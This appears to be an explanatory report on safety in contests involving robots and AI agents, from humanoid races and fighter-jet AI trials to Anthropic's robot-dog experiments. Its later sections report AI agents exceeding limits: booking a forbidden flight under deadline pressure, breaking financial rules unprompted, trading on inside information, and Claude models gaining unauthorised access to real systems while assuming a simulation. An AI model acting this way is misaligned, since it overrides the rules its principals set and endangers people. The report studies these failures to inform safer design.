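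Robots in Beijing's half marathons became much faster within a year. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 21 humanoids started the April 2025 race and six finished. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026) reports that operators guided most of the robots throughout and that every finisher took more than two and a half hours. A year later, the robot Flash won in autonomous mode in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Its average speed was about 7 m/s, three times that of the fastest finishers in 2025, which at equal mass gives it roughly nine times the kinetic energy. The finishing figures don't include how often robots fell or touched people.

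The second games, in August 2026, were also much larger. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) counts 2,056 robots in 51 events, up from just over 500 robots in 26 events the year before.

During preparations for the games, a Unitree H1 sprinted down the track, veered off near the finish and hit equipment at the side, according to *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026). At the games, some robots could not brake after the finish and hit the safety wall at the end of the track, according to *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (Yicai Global, 2026). Neither account mentions an injury or specifies whether the robots were autonomous or remotely controlled. The wall stopped the robots that ran past the finish, but it could not stop the H1, which left the track at the side, where staff might stand.

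The winner of the 100-metre final finished in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s. If a robot can slow down at 3 m/s² without falling, it needs about 22 metres to stop from that speed. From 3.8 m/s, the H1's average speed in the 2025 1,500 metres, it needs 2.4 metres. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so if robots become twice as fast, organisers need to make the run-off area about four times as long.

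### Why a legged robot is hard to stop

Cutting the power can usually stop a factory machine safely. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not work for a walking humanoid. The robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If the power stays on, the robot can stand still, but a software fault could make it move or fall.

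If a walking robot has one foot in the air when the stop command arrives, it generally has to put that foot down in a suitable place before it can stand still. Braking too hard can also knock it over.

A Siemens team tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work cell. They interrupted its communications in four ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell on one stop in ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all 12 tests.

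The team tentatively compares this response to a category 1 stop, a controlled stop followed by removal of power. But a standing humanoid would fall without power, so it would first have to sit, kneel or hang from a support. If it remains standing under power, the stop is closer to category 2 and would not count as an emergency stop.

Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics sells for warehouse work, has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped safely, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Losing communication with the robot also triggers the stop. The company did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and its *Built for the Real World* says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

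### Falls at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was an early large-scale test of what happens when such robots fall. In the June 2015 final, robots had an hour to complete disaster-response tasks such as driving a car, opening a door and cutting a hole in a wall. The robots were partly autonomous. Software handled balance and much of the movement, while remote operators selected targets and corrected mistakes.

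Robohub (2014) reported that DARPA had removed the safety tethers that supported robots in the previous round. DARPA required every finalist to use the same model of wireless emergency stop but let teams decide how to integrate it, according to the manufacturer, Humanistic Robotics (2015).

Nearly all the robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell at least once, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. IEEE Spectrum describes people rushing in with a lifting frame after falls on the first day. Team members in helmets and safety vests stood by to help. A robot that needed their help had to restart the task and received a ten-minute penalty, according to New Atlas.

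The penalty gave teams a reason to build robots that could recover without help, which also kept people away from the machines. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which had tracks on its limbs, got up after a fall and avoided the penalty. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that no two-legged robot that fell managed to get up by itself. But the penalty also gave teams a reason to keep a struggling robot moving when they should have asked for help.

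Atkeson and colleagues' team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, deliberately moved its robot slowly, at one 40-centimetre step every four seconds. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team's software estimated outside forces on the robot and predicted whether they would push it over. If a fall seemed likely, the software froze the current movement but left the balance controller running.

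This prevented two falls in the final. In one case, the robot's forearm failed as the robot began to cut a wall. The arm jammed the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the movement, and an operator guided the robot to safety. The team was the only one to attempt every task on both days without a fall or physical help from people. It scored 14 of 16 points, though it finished its first run with only about 30 seconds left.

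### Predicting whether a stop will work

More recent systems estimate in advance whether the robot can stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates emergency stops from many positions and movements, then trains a neural network to predict which stops will succeed. The network can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state from which it would fall. It works like the monitor in a Simplex design, but it learns from simulation when to switch.

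*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to stop a humanoid robot upright only if two separate estimates agree that this is feasible. Otherwise, it makes the joints resist movement, so that the robot falls less violently than if it lost power.

In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that started from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 m/s, but reached the limit of what it could recover from at around 2 to 3 m/s. The trials used a Unitree G1, so the figures do not apply directly to other robots. Still, the H1 averaged 3.8 m/s in its 2025 race, which suggests that a racing humanoid may spend much of its time unable to stop without falling.

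When the software approved a stop, it was right 99.78% of the time. It approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed. If both figures come from the same trials, the software also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded, and the robot would have gone down unnecessarily each time. Going down may be reasonable in an empty area, but it could be dangerous if someone is standing beside the robot.

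### Limits on contact and distance

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, includes two ways for people to share a space with a moving robot. With **speed and separation monitoring**, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. With **power and force limiting**, the robot may touch people, but designers must keep the force and pressure below set limits.

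The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot bumps it briefly or clamps it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification whose limits the 2025 revision incorporated, allows 140 newtons of clamping force on a hand or finger and twice that in a brief impact. Pressure needs a separate limit because a sharp edge concentrates the force. A force of 140 newtons produces 70 N/cm² when spread over 2 cm² but 700 N/cm² over 0.2 cm², well above the specification's clamping limits of roughly 190 to 300 N/cm² for hands and fingers.

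The pressure limits come from tests of when adults begin to feel pain, so they may not be suitable for children. But a chess robot needs only a tiny fraction of the permitted force. If a gripper lifts a 50-gram piece between two pads with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each pad needs to press with only about 0.5 newtons. A gripper physically limited to 5 newtons would have about ten times the force it needs and would be very unlikely to break a finger.

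For separation, Ding and colleagues use a formula from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains, which detect a person crossing a row of light beams:

S = KT + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the robot stops. C allows for how far part of the body can reach through the curtain before the beams detect it. C equals 8(d − 14), where d is the smallest object the curtain can detect, in millimetres.

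For the Siemens work cell, the longest delays were:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller receives the signal | 10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 39 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms |

The total is about 1.1 seconds. If the curtain detects objects of 30 mm or more, C is 128 mm, and the required distance is:

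S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm, or about 1.9 metres

This assumes the radio works normally. The system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats a missing message as a lost connection. With that delay, T is nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance is about 2.2 metres. The work cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres, so either distance takes up much of it.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays in one place. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could move up to 0.55 metres closer in 1.1 seconds. At 3.8 m/s, it would cover more than 4 metres and probably need longer to stop.

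Tech Briefs points out that keeping a distance is also awkward for a robot whose job is to handle things or work with people. The same is true of a robot that plays chess across a table, though it could wait to move until the player's hand has left the board.

### A standard for robots that balance

The existing standards leave a gap. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the driverless industrial truck standard excludes robots that balance, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial workplaces.

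ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review, several stages from publication. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, among others. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

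The draft would not cover most public contests. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. Both limits would exclude the remotely controlled H1s in Beijing. Organisers could still use its methods, but they would have to add their own rules for spectators, children and races.

### Central stops, weapon locks and closed arenas

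School contests often rely on a central system to disable every robot. Robots in the FIRST Robotics Competition, a contest for secondary-school teams, can weigh more than 50 kg. A field computer enables all the robots at the start of a match and disables them at the end. Each team also has an emergency stop button that disables its own robot for the rest of the match. If a robot stops receiving control messages, its controller switches off the motors. A light on each robot shows whether it is enabled, and people have to wait for a signal before they enter the field.

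The central system is useful because matches begin with an autonomous period, when teams are not driving their robots. Officials don't have to rely on several teenagers to stop their robots at the same moment. But disabling a robot does not release a stretched spring or empty a compressed-air tank, so teams still need to make stored energy safe before reaching inside.

Other contests put more of the stopping equipment on each robot. The 2026 rules of the European Land Robot Trial (ELROB, 2025) have separate sections on wireless stops and stop buttons mounted on the vehicle. DARPA required its wireless stop on every mobile robot heavier than 0.5 kg in its underground contest.

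Combat robots are usually remotely controlled and carry weapons designed to damage each other. A 10 kg disc, 40 centimetres across and spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, stores about 9,900 joules, roughly the energy of a 110 kg robot moving at 13 m/s. If the radio fails and the motor switches off, the disc keeps spinning until friction or a brake stops it.

Combat events therefore usually combine several protections. A robot must stop driving and cut power to its weapon when it loses the radio signal. Walls, and usually a roof, contain the robots and any fragments. Outside the arena, a mechanical lock, such as a pin through the weapon, holds the weapon still even if someone switches on the wrong circuit. People are still exposed while they fit or remove the lock, so they should do this only after the weapon has stopped and, as far as possible, with the power off.

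With humanoids, a central disable command should trigger each robot's own stopping routine instead of cutting its power. If every player in a robot football match lost power, they would all fall, perhaps onto a referee. People should stay at least a robot's height away from each robot until it is sitting, lying down or held by a support.

### Blaming the person or changing the machine

Some coverage of the Moscow accident emphasised the boy's mistake. PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* reports that moving so soon apparently broke the safety rules, and that his parents were reportedly contacting the prosecutor's office.

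A rule can reduce risk, especially among trained adults who have practised it, but a child playing chess will sometimes move too early. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 moves. If the robot plays three games at once and each opponent makes 40 moves, the chance of at least one early move per session is 11%. Over ten sessions, it is 70%. Lazarev said the robot had played many matches without incident, but this does not show that players always waited, because they may have moved early without a finger in the gripper's path.

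Trained operators make predictable mistakes too. At the 2015 Robotics Challenge, operators on each of the top six teams made a major error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were responsible for many of the failures as well as much of the good performance, though they had expected the robots to be the main problem. They recommend simpler controls, ways to undo mistakes, and a stop button much larger than the "go" button.

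The draft of ISO 25785-1 similarly covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. For a chess robot, that would include a player reaching over the board too soon. The designers could limit the grip force, make the arm pause whenever a hand is over the board, and provide a release that any adult at the table can operate. Pausing would slow the games, particularly when the robot has three opponents. Limiting the grip force would add almost no time, and it would still work if a player reached in too soon and the detector missed the hand.

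## How do AI agents behave when they control equipment and are set to win?

An agent that learns by trial and error can arrive at a tactic that nobody chose. Language models, by contrast, receive their safety rules as text alongside a task, and may follow the rules less closely when the task becomes difficult.

Trained policies have flown simulated and real fighter jets. Physical tests of language models are much smaller. Most of the evidence on how these models behave under pressure comes from simulated tasks such as booking travel or investing money.

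### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other in close-range air battles. An agent from the company Heron Systems won the final in August 2020. It then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force pilot flying in a virtual reality headset, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

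DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the contest and the practice opponents that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for it. The best of these used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually settles on the actions that earn the highest total. It practised against copies of itself:

1. The newest version fights older versions, and meets the stronger ones more often.
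2. When it wins often enough, the system saves a copy and adds it to the pool of opponents.
3. Training continues against the larger pool.

The simulator gives a score only at the end of a fight, which makes learning harder. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, for example for getting behind the opponent. But DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour, so they started their agent on easier tasks instead.

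Heron's agent won with a very aggressive tactic. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired its gun as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. In training contests, human pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet (152 metres) apart and may not face off directly. The distance is meant to prevent accidents, but it also makes sense in real combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

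A rough calculation shows what the 500-foot rule would have cost the agent. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at 500 m/s. One turns away at nine times the acceleration of gravity (88 m/s²) and the other flies straight on. In t seconds, the turn moves the first aircraft sideways by about ½ × 88 × t² metres:

| Distance between the aircraft as they pass | Time needed to turn away | Distance at which the turn must start |
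|---|---|---|
| 500 feet (152 m) | 1.9 s | 930 m |
| 100 feet (30 m) | 0.8 s | 415 m |

An F-16's gun points forward, so passing closer lets the agent aim at its opponent for about one second longer. That is a large advantage because the whole approach takes only a few seconds.

Heron's agent destroyed 213 aircraft in fights against other agents and lost 16. DeMay and colleagues write that accurate forward gun attacks were key to its success, which included a 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin's agent in the final. Losing one aircraft for every 13 destroyed is an excellent record in a simulator, where a loss means only a lost round, but no air force would accept that rate in a training exercise with real aircraft.

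The agents also had perfect information about where their opponents were, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. A real aircraft has to estimate an opponent's position from its sensors. At a closing speed of 500 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the opponent 50 metres closer than the latest reading indicates. A pass that misses by 30 metres in the simulator could end in a collision in real flight.

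The simulated agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines or combat training rules (Defense News, 2024), so Heron's agent did not disobey an instruction. The contest is evidence of what agents learn when their training leaves out safety rules, but it cannot show whether they would break rules they had learned.

The trials had no prize money, but DeMay and colleagues found that the competition itself strongly motivated the teams. Removing the prize may therefore leave much of the pressure to win.

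### AI agents in a real fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, they flew it in mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. Two pilots stayed on board the X-62A for safety, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

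The team increased the danger gradually. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* explains that the agents taught themselves to fight in billions of simulations, and flew the real aircraft only once the simulations showed they were routinely safe. The first flights did not include dogfights. The agents later flew against the crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking ones, and finally nose-to-nose encounters.

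In those encounters, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 mph (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That distance is four times the 500-foot minimum for human pilots and 20 times the distance of the Heron agent's closest passes. The 1,200 mph is probably their closing speed. If so, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which is how long a safety pilot had to notice that the agent was not turning away and take over.

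Accounts differ slightly on the number of flights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) gives the Pentagon's figure of 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, which would make the total higher.

### How the team imposed the training rules

The team used several layers of protection. The first was in the training itself. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the real flights. The Pentagon's update, which DefenseScoop quotes, says that the team developed new ways to train agents to comply with requirements and to test whether they did. The requirements covered:

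- staying within the aircraft's flight limits
- avoiding the ground and other aircraft
- following combat training rules
- respecting the zones for using weapons and keeping the line of fire clear.

An agent has a strong tendency to follow a rule it learned from rewards, but it may break the rule in a situation its training did not include. The X-62A therefore also has a "safety trip" system. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits this system with letting the team update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours without safety problems. The Simplex architecture likewise lets engineers change the main controller. As the last safeguard, the pilots on board had their own switch for disengaging the agent.

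The team relied heavily on this freedom, making more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Defense One reports that engineers loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and that the aircraft could switch between versions of an agent in the air. An admission test like those in student racing would be of little use for software that changes this fast, so safety depended mainly on the parts that stayed the same.

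### Did the agents break the rules?

DARPA said in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Kohler adds that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that the pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either.

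This record is good but incomplete. Officials kept the win-loss results secret and did not publish how often an agent came close to a limit. A safety pilot takes over to prevent an accident, so the absence of a takeover does not rule out smaller breaches. The number of flights is also small. Even if each flight had a 13% chance of needing a takeover, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 21 flights.

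Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that trust in an agent depended on whether it achieved its objectives while following the norms for human pilots. According to Defense One, he also said that some of the agents' behaviour had differed from what the team expected. Hefron described gaps between the simulated and real tests. Neither gave examples. Unexpected behaviour can be harmless, but it makes it harder for a safety pilot to judge when to step in.

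Air combat also creates a strong incentive to remove human control. DefenseScoop reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that people could supervise an AI in combat, but that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He argued that people are too slow, estimating that the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to act and an AI only a microsecond.

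A microsecond can cover only a small part of the calculation. The racing software described earlier took about 0.3 seconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, no faster than Kendall's pilots. His argument is stronger for decisions that take a person several seconds. But it applies to any contest in which the first to act wins, and every competitor in such a contest has a reason to weaken human override unless the rules require all of them to keep it.

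### Flights from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it at more than 550 mph in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Using a real sensor reduces one of AlphaDogfight's main limitations, which was that its agents had perfect information.

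Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel set of flights tested improved safety rules that prevent an agent from exceeding limits set by its users. The same flights added an agent from an outside supplier. Limits outside the agent become more useful as the number of suppliers grows, because the Air Force does not have to rely on each supplier's training methods. Kohler gives no figures for how often the new rules were triggered.

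By July 2026, an AI agent was also flying an ordinary fleet F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The next programme will test several agents in flight, as well as combat beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see their opponents. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems, so agents have probably flown many more fights than public sources cover in detail.

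### A robot dog heads for the other team

Language models have controlled much smaller machines. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how much Claude could help people program a four-legged robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the experiment. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, formed two random teams of four. One team could use Claude and the other could not. Each team had a day to make its robot dog fetch a beach ball, in three stages:

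1. Drive the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller.
2. Connect a computer to the robot, read its camera and lidar, and write a program for steering it to the ball.
3. Write a program that finds and fetches the ball without human steering.

The team with Claude connected to its robot dog much sooner. It was controlling the dog with a program that Claude had largely written, while the other team sat at a table trying to connect to its own. The team with Claude then told its dog to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, which is 5 metres. The other team's table was closer than that.

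The robot headed for the people at the table. The event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hurt anyone or damaged anything. This was a near miss by the definitions used for the car races.

Anthropic blames a human arithmetic error, which is plausible because people in a hurry can forget even to multiply one by five. But Claude had written most of the program, and the company was describing its own product and staff. Anthropic does not say in its account who chose the five seconds or whether anyone had asked Claude to check for obstacles.

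Either way, nothing between the command and the motors compared the distance with the free space ahead, although the robot's lidar could have measured that space. Similarly, nothing rejected an impossible steering angle in the DevBot crash at Thruxton.

The last safeguard was a person catching the robot by hand. This works with a small machine at walking pace if someone is close enough to reach it in under five seconds, but it puts that person's hands near moving leg joints. The robots could also do backflips, which startled several people watching.

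The two teams were competing, but the report does not link the error to the competition. Neither robot was trying to beat the other, and Claude's task was to help its team with the programming.

By the end of the day, the team with Claude had completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. Neither team's robot could fetch the ball by itself. The Claude team's robot dog could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but its control was too imprecise to bring the ball back. At first, its detector also confused the green ball with the green artificial grass, because the team had trained it to look for green.

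The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the other team. Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software. If they were right, people who rely on an AI-written controller may progress faster but become less able to recognise its mistakes.

### Claude without a team

Anthropic repeated the experiment without the human teams. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, worked from a laptop plugged into the robot. A researcher entered the first instruction, approved the model's commands and allowed it to move on to each new task. Before the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had failed to do the tasks alone.

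| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that all completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time for five tasks | Did not finish all five | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was almost 19 times as fast as the better human team. The tasks were connecting to the robot and programming it, so the comparison does not show that the model was better at controlling the robot's movements.

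The model still failed to retrieve the ball. It could position the robot dog behind the ball to push it back, but it controlled the movement poorly. Ilie and colleagues explain that the task requires constant correction, because the operator has to notice when the ball is rolling off course and adjust the next push. People managed it with a handheld controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, so the hardware was capable of it.

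The researcher's approval was a form of human override, but such approval gets harder as models get faster. If the 1,045 lines cover the same five tasks, a person would have to check about 86 lines a minute to read them all in the 12 minutes. Reading the code would not be enough either, because an instruction to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the table is.

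The second experiment measured what the model could do with a robot. The model had no rival and no prize, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about what risks the model would take to win.

### Simulated tests with deadlines

Several experiments have tested whether language models break stated rules under pressure. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) adapted tests of travel planning, web use and software tools, and added a medical scenario. They gave each agent strict rules and a goal that was hard or impossible to reach without breaking them.

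In one case, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and, after confirming that no alternative would work, decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent again found no workable option, but it declined the task.

This looks a lot like the recovery modes of Talos and Skynet in the 2007 Urban Challenge, which relaxed the vehicles' limits after a period without progress. But engineers had written those modes, so they knew which limits the vehicles would relax and in what order, whereas nobody had programmed the travel agent to treat the flight ban as optional.

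To measure rule-following, Jiang and Tang calculated the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step and averaged this over the whole task. The results for agents without extra protection were:

| Model | Rule-following, low pressure | Rule-following, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |
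| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o also reached its goal more often, perhaps because breaking the rules removed an obstacle, but the other models' success changed little or fell. The success measure counted a goal as reached even when the agent broke a rule on the way.

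Even under low pressure, the best model satisfied only 71% of the rules. An average score can also be high despite a serious breach. An agent that follows its one rule for nine steps and breaks it on the tenth scores 0.9, even though that one breach might injure somebody if the agent controls a robot.

Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models construct arguments for breaking the rules. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores for such arguments and the largest drops in rule-following, but Llama-3-70B had the third-highest score and by far the smallest drop. GPT-4o also scored the arguments, including its own.

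Two simple remedies did not help GPT-4o. Its rule-following fell by 0.166 under pressure with no remedy, 0.172 when the instructions repeated the rules prominently, and 0.180 when the model reviewed its own plan first. Hiding the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that made the plan worked somewhat better, reducing the drop from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o and from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

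The tests applied pressure only through text, and nothing real was at stake. Jiang and Tang consider their results a conservative lower bound on the risk in real use. They may be right, but the experiments do not establish this, and an agent might behave more carefully when controlling a real machine.

### Simulated tests with targets and other parties

A contest gives an agent a score to maximise, and a financial target works in a similar way. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in five simulated financial scenarios. In some runs nobody asked the agent to break a safety rule. In others the user asked it to, or another simulated character put pressure on it. The table gives the average percentage of violations over three sets of runs:

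| Model | Nobody asks | User asks | Another character applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.8 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| o3-mini | 18.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3 | 32.6 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 |

The first column matters most for contests, because organisers will rarely ask a machine to break a rule. Even without being asked, the models broke rules in 10% to 30% of cases while pursuing their task. In one comparison, every model refused an explicit request to exceed a limit, but several exceeded it when left to pursue a target for investment returns on their own. Testing only whether a model refuses bad requests would not detect this behaviour.

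Pressure from another party had no consistent effect. Compared with the first column, violations rose in five of the eight models, fell in two and hardly changed in one. The characters were also not competing for the same prize.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studies a similar conflict in purchasing, where an agent must choose a certified supplier even though breaking that rule would save the company money. It also describes an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), in which GPT-4 acted as a trader in a simulation. After its manager pressed for better results, the model traded illegally on inside information.

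Research on language models that plan for robots has focused on hazards. *SafeMind* (2025) introduces a benchmark for such planners and finds that leading models, including GPT-4o, remain prone to safety-critical failures. Adding three safety modules to the planner made it considerably safer, and it still completed about as many tasks. This suggests that planners can be made safer without losing much performance in ordinary tasks, although even a small loss can matter in a race.

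### When an agent treats the real world as a simulation

Teams often develop an agent in a simulator and then connect it to a machine. A trained policy like the one on the X-62A responds to its inputs without a separate instruction about whether they are real. A language model can be given such an instruction, but the instruction may be wrong.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while taking computer-security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

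The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. When Anthropic replayed the case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. The model stopped when it later discovered the mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

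Claude Opus 4.7, the model from the second robot dog experiment, made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not yet analysed it in the same depth.

None of these models was controlling a machine, but the same mistake could be dangerous with equipment. A model that treats a robot arm as simulated might accept a collision as a harmless way to learn something. If testers tell a model it is in a simulation but leave a real robot connected, they remove a reason for caution.

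The cases also make simulated safety tests harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. The same caution applies to the travel and finance experiments, because a model that recognises a test may take more or fewer risks than it would with real equipment.

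### Missing evidence on physical rivals

None of these experiments had a language model control real equipment against a rival. The robot dog tests were physical but had no opposing robot. The travel and finance tests measured rule-breaking but involved no machines and no competition between agents.

There is more evidence for trained policies, but it also has gaps. AlphaDogfight was a real competition, but it took place in simulation. The X-62A physically flew against a human opponent, but the results that would show how winning affected risk are secret. Drone races have trained policies and physical rivals, but their published results mostly cover speed and crashes, with little on how often a drone nearly broke a safety limit.

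A direct experiment would use the same agent, machine and task throughout, and change only whether the agent had a rival and a reward for winning. An independent monitor would count how often the agent tried to exceed a stated limit, including attempts the monitor blocked. The second robot dog experiment had three runs, but researchers would need about 200 with a rival and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of runs with such an attempt, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

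## How should a contest between AI agents with real equipment be made safe?

Suppose two language-model agents each control a 15 kg robot dog, 70 centimetres long, in an arena 10 metres square. They race to retrieve a ball from the middle, and the first dog to bring it back to its own corner wins. There are no published results from a contest like this, so its organisers would have to draw on driverless racing and single-robot trials such as Project Fetch, in which a robot dog headed for people at a table.

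### Choosing the speed, distances and timeout

The speed cap comes first, because every distance depends on it. Suppose a dog can slow down at 2 m/s² without stumbling and takes 0.3 seconds to begin slowing. Cameras above the arena locate its centre to within 0.1 metres. The geofence formula gives the clearance the dog's nose needs, so the organisers must add half the dog's length to get the margin for its centre. At 1 m/s:

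m = 0.35 + 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 + 1²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 metre

Two dogs walking straight at each other each need this margin, so they must start braking when their centres are 2 metres apart. Other speeds give these results:

| Speed cap | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance | Margin at the wall | Usable floor | Separation between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
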